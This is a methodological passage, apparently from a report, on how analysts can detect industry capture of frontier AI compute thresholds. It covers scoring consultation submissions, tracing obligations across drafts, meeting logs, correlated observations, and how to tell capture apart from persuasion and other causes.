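A score of 1 means the submitter got the whole change they requested, 0 means the rule didn't change, and a negative score means the rule moved away from the request. The formula doesn't work for a submitter who asked to keep the draft, because the request and the draft are then the same. For that submitter, the analyst records whether the final rule kept the feature.

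The share of its request that a firm won depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the draft sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a firm asks for 10^27, and the final rule has 10^26. The firm got 9 percent of what it asked for in raw FLOP, but half in powers of ten. Measured by the number of developers exempted, it got 75 percent if the draft would have covered twelve developers, the final rule covers three, and the firm's proposal would have covered none. The number of developers exempted is usually the most meaningful scale, because it measures the effect of the change. Powers of ten are a reasonable substitute when training compute is secret.

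Submitters can also distort the score by asking for more than they want. Suppose the final threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which exempts two firms whose largest models used 8×10^25. If one firm asked for 10^26, it scores 1. If the other asked for 10^27 as a bargaining position, it scores a half, although it got the same relief. Inflated demands therefore make successful lobbying look less successful. The score can also overstate influence, because a firm that already knows what officials plan to do can request exactly that and score 1 without having changed anything.

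The analyst can limit this problem by calculating the score twice, once from the stated request and once from the prediction made before reading the file. Fallback positions and requests the same firm made elsewhere also help. Scoring only the direction of the change removes the effect of inflated demands, but it also discards information about the size of the change.

A different error can occur when a submission requests something already in the draft. The Chamber asked the Bureau to keep companies' reports confidential, but the Bureau's proposal had already promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act. If the Bureau had adopted the rule unchanged, a coder who compared the request only with the final text would have counted it as a success for the Chamber.

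*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker, describes the largest recent study of this kind. They used a language model to code about 395,000 positions in more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. Companies' positions agreed with the SEC's draft 64 percent of the time, and small investors' positions 39 percent. When the researchers controlled for the question at issue, companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the draft. For provisions the SEC later adopted, the advantage was only about 1.2 points.

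So most of the companies' advantage was already there when the SEC published the draft. A researcher who compared only drafts with final rules would have missed it. Small investors, by contrast, agreed unusually often with the SEC's decisions to drop a provision, so a study that leaves out abandoned proposals can hide one group's successes. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker stress that they measured agreement, not the effect of the letters, and that their results don't prove capture.

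### Citations and reused wording

The number of times an agency mentions a group in the preamble to a final rule is a poor measure of that group's influence, because agencies also discuss comments that they reject. Spangher and colleagues reproduce a passage in which the EPA answered four points about who should bear the duties in a renewable fuel programme and rejected all of them. A count would record four responses even though the rule did not change.

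In *Hearing, not heeding* (2026), Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change in the binding text. As Tran and colleagues summarise the study, agencies often cite comments that they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that citing a comment helps an agency defend the rule in court while leaving it free to do what it wants. A large developer named throughout a preamble may therefore have won very little. The analyst can still use the preamble to find an agency's stated reason for a decision and compare it with the reasons in the submissions.

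Reused wording is better evidence because it concerns the rule itself. Commenters often suggest exact language, and officials sometimes adopt it. Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of the text of about 2,000 comments from 2000 to 2016 also appeared in the final rules. They expected more overlap for groups that employed former government officials as lobbyists, but found no evidence of it.

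An analyst can start, as the Dodd-Frank study did, by finding phrases that appear in both a submission and the final rule but not in the draft. A person then has to read each match, check whether the phrase is in the binding text or only in the discussion, and search for an earlier source that the submission and the rule could both have copied.

Searching for shared wording can't detect a change in a threshold's number, but it can work well for features that take many words to write, such as a definition of "training run", an exemption for research models or a list of reporting duties. If an unusual definition first appears in one company's submission and then in the law, the company probably had some part in it. The absence of shared wording is much weaker evidence that the company had no influence, because officials can adopt an idea and write the clause themselves.

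### Tracing each obligation

A third approach starts from the draft rule instead of the comments. The analyst lists every obligation in the draft, finds what happened to each one in the final text, and only then checks which ones commenters had addressed. This shows how much a rule changes in places where no commenter asked for a change.

Fan and Yao did this for EPA rules. They chose 36 rules from 2010 to 2022 with 70,075 usable comments. Their software could extract obligations from the drafts of 29 of these rules, and it found 12,243. Commenters had addressed only 684 of those obligations, or 5.6 percent.

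The EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the rest. Most of the revised obligations had drawn no comment. The difference shrank when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, apparently because rules that attract many comments change more throughout. The odds of revision were then 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may be no difference.

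Commenters' support or opposition made no clear difference to whether the EPA revised an obligation. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those with at least one supporter, a gap that chance could easily produce. Some obligations had both and are counted in both groups.

These results are a good reason not to credit industry with a change merely because it followed industry's comments, since a revised threshold is unsurprising if about half of all obligations change anyway. But the results don't show that comments have no effect, because "revised" covers any change, whether or not commenters wanted it. The sample also leaves out many of the most detailed comments. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attachment, the format that many organisations use, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of only 1,634 attachments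 in the 36 rules.

Fan and Yao's most useful result for thresholds is that the software comparing the drafts with the final text often disagreed with their own judgment of which changes mattered. The software measured how similar two passages were and classed very similar ones as merely edited. Fan and Yao then read the passages themselves and judged whether a regulated company would have to behave differently. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.82), but the software's agreement with their joint verdict was only 0.14. It had classed 58 of the heavily discussed obligations as merely edited, and their corrections reduced that group to 15. Software of this kind would also class a tenfold rise in a compute threshold as a minor edit.

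Other choices about matching can change the results just as much. Fan and Yao found that the EPA dropped very few obligations and left almost half unchanged. Andrew Leahey, writing on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website in 2026, found that only about a third of proposed obligations across many agencies survived unchanged and that most disappeared. The two studies cover different rules, but their matching methods probably explain part of the difference. When Fan and Yao required an obligation to stay in the same numbered section, the share that counted as substantially modified rose from 27.4 to 61.8 percent, because the EPA often renumbers sections.

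An AI threshold is short enough to trace by hand. The analyst makes a table with a row for each feature in the codebook and a column for each dated version of the text, then marks the version in which each change first appeared. A change that appeared before a company submitted its request can't be a response to that submission.

### Many scores from one decision

Even perfect coding leaves a statistical problem, because a single decision can determine the outcome of many requests. Suppose 12 firms ask for a higher threshold, five civil-society groups oppose it, and the threshold rises. The firms score 12 out of 12 and the groups 0 out of 5, which looks like overwhelming evidence that officials favour firms.

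A standard test would support the same conclusion. It would treat the file as 17 separate results, 12 successes and five failures, and calculate the probability that every success went to a firm by chance. There are 6,188 ways to choose which five of the 17 submitters fail, and only one of them consists of the five civil-society groups, so the probability would be about 0.0002.

Officials made one decision that settled all 17 scores. If they had tossed a coin, the result would have been either 12 out of 12 and 0 out of 5, or 0 out of 12 and 5 out of 5. The correct probability of the firms getting a perfect score by chance is therefore 0.5, so the file contains almost no statistical evidence of favouritism.

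The general formula for the number of independent observations in a set of n related scores is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores, once the analyst has coded them all as wins or losses for industry. When a single decision determines every score, ρ is 1, and 17 scores are worth one observation. Fifty more letters from firms would still leave one observation.

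Scoring whole coalitions, as *Policy Influence* does, avoids some of this false precision. The 12 firms would then count as one winner and the five groups as one loser. The evidence would still come from only one decision, but it would no longer look like evidence from 17.

### Coding several features or several rules

A researcher can get more evidence by scoring every feature that the two sides disputed. In the invented case below, the civil-society groups defended the draft throughout.

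| Feature | Draft | Firms' request | Final rule | Who got their way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 | Firms |
| Metric | Compute | None | Compute | Not disputed |
| What counts | All training | Initial training only | All training | Groups |
| Exemptions | None | Open-weight models | None | Groups |
| Updating | Increases or decreases | Increases only | Increases or decreases | Groups |
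| Duties | Quarterly reports | Annual reports | Annual reports | Firms |

The firms won two of the five disputes, though someone who looked only at the numerical threshold would have reported a complete victory for industry. That share is close to the 42 percent of issues on which the agencies in Shapiro's study made changes, so it would be hard to call the result unusual.

A simple count of wins treats the features as equally important, which they rarely are. If the higher number exempts nine of the twelve developers, the groups' three wins protect rules that now apply to only three companies. Alongside the count, the analyst should report who each change relieved and what duties it removed. The list of features should also stay fixed, because splitting "duties" into ten rows could turn one win into ten.

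If the firms had won all five disputes, the evidence would look much stronger, because five independent coin tosses all come up heads only about 3 percent of the time (1 in 32). But officials often settle features together, for example by accepting a higher number in exchange for stricter duties, or by adopting one side's whole proposal. If the correlation between the features were 0.5, the formula would reduce the five results to fewer than two independent observations. Coding several features therefore describes what happened better but improves the statistics only modestly.

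Features that the firms did not ask to change can also serve as a comparison for those they did. If the firms asked for changes to three features and only those three moved, their requests become a more plausible cause. If features that nobody mentioned moved just as far in the same direction, a general change of policy is more likely.

Pooling several rules adds decisions that are closer to independent. The number needed depends on how strong the bias is. If industry's true success rate were 60 percent, an analyst would need about 190 independent disputes to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that rate from an even split at the usual 5 percent significance level. If industry won 90 percent of the time, about a dozen would be enough. The SEC study covered 417 rules, but there are only a handful of frontier AI thresholds.

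Those few thresholds aren't independent either. New York and Illinois adopted California's figures, so a success for industry in California would appear three times in the data, even though legislators may have made the main decision only once. The 2024 proposal has no final rule to compare with its draft. An analyst could enlarge the sample with thresholds from other fields, such as the $10 billion limit in the debit card rule, but would have to assume that officials respond to AI developers much as they respond to banks.

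## Influence that leaves no submission

Coding submissions more carefully can't reveal influence that happened outside the consultation. Suppose a regulator plans a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In January a developer meets the officials and persuades them to use 10^26 instead, and in March they publish a draft with that figure. Ten firms, including the developer, write in to support the draft, ten civil-society groups ask for 10^25, and the regulator adopts the draft unchanged. Someone coding the submissions would find equal numbers on each side, a developer that asked only to keep the draft, and a threshold that didn't change, even though the developer had secured the threshold it wanted at the January meeting.

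### Before the draft appears

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, measured how much contact takes place at this early stage. Pierce took his figures on comments from this study, which covers 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Wagner and her colleagues had law students code the EPA's index for each rule, which lists letters, calls and meetings from the years before the draft as well as the comments that followed it.

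The EPA spent almost four years on an average draft and then usually took comments for 60 to 90 days. While writing each draft, it averaged 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. It also exchanged an average of 86 written communications with firms through formal requests for information. During the comment period, industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups 2.4. Industry's lead over public interest groups was therefore about 15 to one in comments, but more than 100 to one in informal contacts during drafting.

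The number of comments was also a poor guide to the number of earlier contacts. Industry commented more on rules that cost society over $100 million a year than on cheaper ones, but Wagner and colleagues found no significant difference in contacts before the draft. A consultation with few submissions may therefore follow just as many private conversations as one with many.

Some of this contact was information-gathering rather than lobbying. The law required the EPA to base its limits on the best-performing plants in each industry, so it needed data that only the plants' owners had. The EPA started more than a third of the informal written exchanges. Officials who want to know how developers count training compute will similarly depend on the developers.

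Some firms used the period to draft the rule themselves. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months turning the company's own operating practices into a 300-page draft regulation, which the company gave to the EPA before the agency had really begun work. The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact", though someone who led such a project has a motive to believe that.

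The study can't show how far the contacts changed the drafts. Industry was involved before the EPA had written anything, so there is no draft from before its involvement to compare with the published one. The EPA also had no duty to log early contacts, and its index is incomplete. Former employees told the researchers that the agency logged contacts regardless of who made them, which suggests the imbalance is real even if the totals are too low.

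Early access may also distort the scores an analyst calculates from the comments. Wagner and colleagues suggest that a firm that has already settled the main points in private will use its formal comment to ask for small changes. A public interest group that sees the draft for the first time may object to its basic design. Agencies resist such objections because a major change can force them to publish a new draft and take comments again. An official who treated both comments identically would then still grant more of the firm's requests.

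The EPA's decisions fit this account. It rejected about a third of the suggestions to weaken a rule and more than half of those to strengthen one. But the students who coded the changes often disagreed, especially about the few that favoured public interest groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Public interest groups also had influence outside the comment file. The EPA issued 73 percent of the rules under court orders after missing legal deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe that public interest groups brought most or all of those lawsuits. The lawsuits got the rules written sooner, though the rush may have made the EPA more dependent on industry's information. After publication, the EPA revised 70 percent of the rules at least once, mostly without notice and comment. Courts reached a final judgment on six rules, and environmental groups won five of those cases. An analyst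 who looked only at the final rule would miss these later changes, which went in both directions.

### Meetings during White House review

American agencies send their most important rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, before publishing them. OIRA reviews the draft and final versions and can press for changes. It also meets outsiders who want a rule changed and keeps a public log of the meetings.

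The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, analysed this log in 2011. Its *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that industry representatives made up 65 percent of the participants and public interest groups 12 percent. Rules discussed at a meeting were 29 percent more likely to change than other rules. That comparison is weak evidence of influence, because a costly or badly drafted rule is likely to attract both lobbyists and corrections.

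Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review. They used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text an agency submitted with the text that came out. Rules that drew more lobbying tended to change more. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. According to Walters's summary, each additional meeting attended only by industry was associated with a rise of 2.3 percentage points in rule change.

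This is better evidence than a count of participants, because it compares two versions of each rule. But the software measures how much text changed, and a long technical correction can alter more words than a new exemption. The study also can't fully separate the effect of the meetings from OIRA's own views. OIRA checks whether a rule's benefits justify its costs, so it may object to expensive rules whether or not anyone visits. Firms that know this have good reason to ask for meetings about rules OIRA already dislikes.

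Meetings with the agencies themselves can be even more one-sided. In The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, Pierce cites law professor Kimberly Krawiec's finding that banks and their associations accounted for 93 percent of the meetings with agency decision-makers about rules under the Dodd-Frank Act.

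A Commerce Department rule that raised the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would probably go through White House review and leave a log entry for each meeting. State AI bills do not go through that review, so an analyst studying them has to look for legislators' calendars and correspondence instead.

### Rules that disappear

Industry may prefer no rule at all, and a study of final rules can't detect when it has prevented one. Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese looked for this influence in data on 69 federal agencies from 2008 to 2014, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*. They argue that an agency learns from heavy lobbying which firms are willing and able to fight it in Congress, the White House or the courts. The agency may then propose fewer rules, which they call a chilling effect, or withdraw rules it has already proposed, which they call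 a retreating effect.

Researchers found signs that business lobbying both prevents proposals and gets them withdrawn. An increase of one standard deviation in business lobbying was associated with a 25 percent fall in the number of proposals, after controlling for the president in office and other factors. When businesses had spent heavily on lobbying an agency before it published a proposal and then opposed the proposal in their comments, the agency was almost certain to withdraw it. Older lobbying seemed to matter less, perhaps because an agency can learn little from it about what a firm would do now.

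Counting only final rules could understate how often industry wins. Suppose a regulator proposes ten rules. Industry strongly opposes four, and the regulator withdraws all four. It finalises the other six, changing two in industry's favour. A researcher who studied only the final rules would count two industry wins out of six, while one who included the withdrawn rules would count six out of ten. Neither count would include rules that the regulator never dared to propose.

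These findings are correlations too. An agency might propose fewer rules because its leaders or its allies in Congress oppose regulation, and firms might lobby more because they see a chance of success. Withdrawing a rule can also be the right decision if the comments revealed a serious mistake, and it isn't always a victory for companies, as the SEC study's finding on small investors suggests.

### What officials know and take for granted

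Influence can begin even earlier, when officials are still learning what the problem is. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry could capture American AI policy and what the results would look like. The routes they identified include:

- setting the agenda, so that officials spend their time on some problems and not others;
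- funding or employing the academics whose advice officials seek;
- managing the information that reaches officials;
- using a company's prestige, which makes officials inclined to defer to it;
- shaping what the media report.

A consultation file would record few of these routes. An official who reads a paper by an academic with a company grant may never learn about the grant, and the paper may be correct anyway. An analyst can use the 17 interviews to decide where to look, but not to establish how common any of these routes is or whether one of them changed a particular threshold.

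Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure such activity. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The most frequent argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

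The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Twenty-five came from their existing collection of stories about corporate influence. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The revolving door, in which people move between government and industry, appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent. The low figures probably reflect the limits of journalism more than the amount of lobbying, because reporters can't cover private meetings they never hear about.

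The coding was difficult too. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They listed exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and kept only the labels they agreed on. That makes the final list more careful, but another pair might have settled on a different one.

Birhane and colleagues say their study doesn't measure the extent of capture or show that any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. Their definition is also much wider than the one used by Carpenter and Moss. A company that ignores copyright law may do great harm, but it hasn't necessarily turned the law towards its own interest. The count is best read as a survey of reported corporate behaviour, and the full list is useful to an analyst who has considered only lobbying.

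Officials may also come to share an industry's view without any pressure. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) uses ethnography, or close observation of the people involved, to study how rules on digital trade entered international trade agreements. The title refers to an idea in political theory that power includes shaping what people want and regard as normal, as well as winning arguments and keeping subjects off the agenda.

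Officials at first had no agenda on data and digital trade. According to Li, lobbyists joined the policymaking networks and widened the idea of the public interest until it included their companies' interests. The officials then agreed with the companies without coercion or obvious corruption. On this account, a typical sign of capture is that everyone appears to agree.

Companies and safety groups might argue over whether a threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 while nobody asks whether compute is the right measure. Coding the submissions would then show a lively dispute about a question that industry had already framed. An analyst can test for this by checking whether anyone challenged the metric. In the 2024 consultation on AI reporting, the Center for Data Innovation did, which suggests that people had not simply taken compute for granted.

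Agreement between officials and industry is weak evidence of capture by itself, because people also agree when an argument is good. If an analyst treats conflict as a sign of lobbying and consensus as a sign of deeper capture, no set of submissions could count against the theory. Li's close observation can show how officials formed their views in one case, which submissions can't, but not how often the same thing happens elsewhere. There is also no standard test for this kind of influence. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies of it and found seven different descriptions and ten proposed mechanisms.

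### Thresholds that developers set themselves

Like the law in Illinois, California's SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own capability thresholds, so a consultation file won't record the choice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the bill sets no particular standard for the safety frameworks in which developers describe these thresholds.

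Two developers with equally capable models could therefore set very different thresholds. One might apply extra safeguards as soon as a model gives a biology student useful help towards making a weapon, while the other might wait until a model can guide a complete novice through the whole process. Both could comply with the law, and neither would have to propose its threshold to the public, invite comments or explain why it rejected a stricter one.

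Legislators may have good reasons to leave the choice to companies, so delegating it isn't capture in itself. Developers know their own models best, tests change quickly, and a level of ability fixed in a statute could soon be out of date. If industry captured anything here, it was the decision to delegate, and the evidence would be in the history of the bill, which legislators narrowed before passing it.

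The law does create a different record, because a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An analyst can save each version and compare the capability thresholds, as they would with successive drafts of a rule. If a company raised a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, that would be a stronger sign of self-interest than anything it wrote to a consultation.

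Parts of this record will stay secret. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe what they removed and why as far as those concerns allow. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries, or developers' reports of critical safety incidents, under the state's Public Records Act.

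### Firms that write because they expect to lose

Readers can also infer too much from a large number of submissions. A firm with direct access to officials may see little need for a long public submission, while a rival without that access has to make its whole case in writing. If forty start-ups send letters and the largest developer sends none, that developer could have had no interest in the rule, or it could have already told officials what it wanted. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, was the work of drafters who involved industry directly, so written comments were never industry's only means of influencing it.

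Firms also comment to preserve their chance to challenge a rule they expect to dislike. In the United States, courts usually refuse to hear objections that nobody first raised with the agency during notice and comment, which Walters notes gives firms a strong incentive to comment. A developer that expects an unwelcome threshold will therefore submit every objection it might later need in court, so a long submission may show that its private lobbying failed.

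This legal motive would apply to a federal rule on AI thresholds, but probably not to California's online form, which only informs a recommendation to the legislature. Firms that use the form may still fear a bad result.

Firms can both meet officials privately and submit public comments. In the 90 EPA rules, industry had far more early contacts than anyone else and also sent most of the comments. A large number of submissions therefore can't show whether firms had private access. The analyst needs a separate record of who met the officials and when.

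### Other records to look for

The analyst should add each meeting, email and draft, with its date, to the table that traces the threshold across versions. If the number changed between two internal drafts, the analyst should look most closely at the contacts in the weeks before the change.

White House meeting logs show how useful a simple register can be. Haeder and Yackee's *Out of the public's eye?* describes the logs as a way to track lobbying during regulatory review, with data going back to January 2005. During the Obama administration, the logs showed that OIRA had already held ten meetings with industry about coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations, before the EPA had proposed a rule. Anyone waiting for the comment file would not have known about these meetings at the time. The Center for Progressive Reform's *While EPA Delays Decision on Coal Ash* reported that no other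 topic had led to so many meetings under that administration.

Spending records are easier to find but harder to connect to a threshold. Five large technology companies spent almost $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to The Regulatory Review, but that total covers every issue they lobbied on. An analyst should look for filings that name the relevant bill or agency and check whether spending rose before the draft appeared.

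| Record | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting registers and officials' calendars | Who had access, how often, and whether they met before or after a change | What each side asked for, and informal calls |
| Earlier drafts, including internal ones | The version in which the threshold first changed | Why officials changed it |
| Emails and notes obtained through records requests | The actual request, any wording a company supplied, and the officials' reply | Exempt or redacted passages, and anything nobody wrote down |
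| Lobbying disclosures | Who paid for lobbying, how much they spent, and often which bills it concerned | The position taken on a particular threshold |
| Files on withdrawn proposals | Who opposed a rule that never became final | Rules that officials decided not to propose |
| Each published version of a developer's safety framework | Whether the company loosened its own capability thresholds, and when | Redacted details and the internal debate |

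## Telling capture from persuasion and other causes

Meeting logs and emails may show that a developer asked officials for a higher threshold shortly before they adopted one. The officials could still have raised it because the developer was right, because another state had chosen the same figure, or because they had already planned to. To call the change capture, an analyst has to show that it harmed the public and that industry pressure helped cause it.

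### Three things to prove

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition of capture into a standard of proof, which Carpenter develops in another chapter of their book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture should:

- give a "defeasible" account of the public interest;
- show that the policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

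An account is defeasible if evidence or argument could show it is wrong. "The threshold should be as strict as safety requires" is not defeasible, because no finding could contradict it. "The threshold should cover every model that can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and as few others as possible" is defeasible. Critics can object that it ignores cyberattacks, and tests can show which models it ought to cover.

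With an account like this, the analyst can check whether the policy moved away from the public interest. Suppose the threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and nine developers are no longer covered by the rule. If tests show that none of their models can give a novice that kind of help, the developers have saved money and, on this account, the public has lost nothing. If two of the models can, the change went against the public interest.

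The answer also depends on what the final rule is compared with. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Cary Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a new rule, so that it costs billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than under the stricter rule but worse off than with no rule. If the stricter rule's costs were far out of proportion to its benefits, the public may not have lost anything from the change.

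Carpenter and Moss are less clear about intent. When they explain their definition, they say there is no capture unless the industry "actively and knowingly" pushes regulation away from the public interest, but their list of things to prove includes only intent "in pursuit of this policy shift". A submission in which a developer asks for a threshold of 10^26 is enough to show this looser kind of intent. The stricter kind requires evidence that the developer knew the change would harm the public, which is much harder to find because people tend to believe arguments that suit them. An analyst should say which kind of intent the evidence supports.

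Few cases, if any, meet the whole standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline industry, probably comes closest. Even there, they think it is hard to prove that the industry caused the policy.

### Why agreement is not enough

A threshold that matches what developers asked for is not enough to show capture. Carpenter's chapter lists other possible reasons for a match. Officials may be representing people who want the same thing, the interests of the public and the industry may coincide, or officials may have good reasons to treat some firms differently.

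In an essay for ProMarket (2021), Carpenter explains how different treatment can arise without favouritism. A regulator that simply learns from evidence will have more data on older firms, so it will be less uncertain about their products and may treat them more leniently. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fitted the decisions of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, far better than Stigler's theory did.

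The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a regulator lets a developer with five years of accurate test results use a shorter procedure and makes a newcomer complete the full one. The established developer gains an advantage that it may well have asked for. This looks like entry-barrier capture, though the regulator may only have acted on what it knew about each developer.

The fact that an industry stood to gain from a rule doesn't show that it captured the rule either. The established drug companies that stood to gain most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought hard against both. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, which is a reasonable starting assumption but can't show whether they shaped a particular rule.

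### Rival explanations and the traces they leave

At least six explanations other than capture could account for a threshold that moved in the direction industry wanted. Each should leave some evidence if it is true, and other evidence would count against it.

| Explanation | Trace it should leave | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms supplied true technical information | A specific claim that outsiders can confirm, and a change no larger than the claim supports | Independent experts reject the claim, or officials never checked it |
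| The old threshold had become a poor proxy for risk | Criticism from experts with no stake, published before the firms lobbied | The change goes further than the experts' arguments support, or in the opposite direction |
| Law or alignment with another jurisdiction required the change | A legal duty or matching text with an earlier date, and internal advice that relies on it | Officials had a choice and copied only the provisions that industry liked |
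| Elected leaders changed course | Similar changes across many policies soon after an election or a new appointment | Only the provision that firms had lobbied on changed |
| Officials already agreed | Memos or speeches that take the same position before the firms made contact | Internal drafts that take a different position until the firms intervened |
| Officials set the first draft strict to leave room to bargain | An internal target equal to the final figure | Internal papers that defend the draft figure as the one officials wanted |

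Influence through technical information is especially hard to tell apart from capture, because officials need the information and firms have it. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of Moss and Carpenter's book, describes a theoretical model by Nolan McCarty in which regulators depend on an industry for specialised knowledge. Even regulators who are pursuing the public interest may then make decisions that seem to favour the industry. Those decisions may still be better for the public than banning the industry's activity or leaving it unregulated.

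In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach objects that McCarty's model assumes firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. That assumption is doubtful for AI developers, who often find out what a model can do only after training it. So a developer can honestly give officials a reassuring answer that turns out to be wrong.

Accurate submissions don't rule out capture. *Regulatory capture and quality*, a formal model of lobbying, shows that being able to win officials over can give an industry a reason to produce more information, which reduces uncertainty about the policy. A firm may also report only the facts that help it. The analyst should therefore check where the decisive claim came from as well as whether it was true. Tran and colleagues cite a study of FDA tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts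 of interest or weren't peer reviewed.

Officials' claims that they set a threshold to match another law need similar care. If a higher law left them no choice, lobbying them could not have changed the threshold. If they chose to match another state, lobbying may have influenced them, because companies that operate in both states often want the same rules everywhere. For example, we can't tell from the matching text of the New York and California laws whether legislators or developers cared more about consistency.

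The best evidence for the effect of elected leaders comes from mine safety. Critics of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration blame accidents on the mining industry's dominance of the agency. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that the agency's political appointees affected its enforcement beyond the industry's own influence. In Wallach's summary of their account, the agency goes easier on mines when elected leaders favour business and becomes stricter after an accident shocks the public. If they are right, finding more independent officials would not solve the problem, because the policy comes from elected leaders.

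Offshore drilling is a harder case because there was real misconduct. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, there were documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts involving Minerals Management Service officials and the companies they regulated. Christopher Carrigan nevertheless concluded that the agency put energy production first mainly because voters and legislators wanted it to. Evidence of misconduct does not show that the misconduct caused the policy, because honest officials might have carried out the same policy.

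Companies can also lobby elected leaders, so a political change of course doesn't rule out capture. Carpenter and Moss think, however, that deregulation with voters' approval is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency on its own. An analyst should compare the date the leaders first took their position with the dates of their meetings with developers and of any donations developers made to them.

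A radio case from 1927 shows how easily observers can overlook prior agreement. The Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and scholars later treated this as a classic example of capture by existing stations that wanted to keep rivals out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records and found no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. According to Wallach's summary, engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies. The broadcasters, the supposed winners, were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. Recording what each group asked for would have revealed this division.

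Shapiro suggested that officials may write strict drafts to leave room to bargain, a motive that may not appear in any public record. Without internal papers, an analyst can check whether the same officials usually weaken their drafts by a similar amount, including on provisions that industry did not contest. According to Coglianese, laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce policies that favour one group.

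Several of these explanations may be true at once. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) concedes that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning they have more causes than they needed. The standard of proof allows for this, because it requires only that industry caused an appreciable part of the shift. The analyst has to give reasons to think the threshold would have moved less without industry pressure, but doesn't have to rule out every other cause.

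### Why experts with no stake may want the threshold moved

Researchers who don't work for AI developers also criticize compute thresholds. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend the thresholds but also set out the thresholds' limits. The four researchers worked at the Institute for Law & AI, the RAND Corporation and universities.

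The argument for compute thresholds is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so a threshold can identify the models most likely to have dangerous abilities. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training it, and others can verify the amount afterwards. Because the compute for a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars, a threshold can also spare small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers.

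But compute does not track every risk and is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be. Better algorithms could also greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want regulators to use the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and to have a way of updating it.

An expert who accepts all of this could want to raise or lower the threshold. Suppose that today a model needs 10^26 FLOP to acquire some dangerous ability, and that the largest training runs also use 10^26. Suppose too, for illustration, that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds, while the largest runs grow fourfold. After two years, a model needs only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to acquire the ability, and the largest runs use 1.6 × 10^27.

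A threshold meant to catch every model with that ability would have to fall to a ninth of its original level, while one meant to cover only the frontier would have to rise sixteenfold. Both changes would be responses to the same technical progress, so the analyst has to know the threshold's purpose before judging whether a change served the public.

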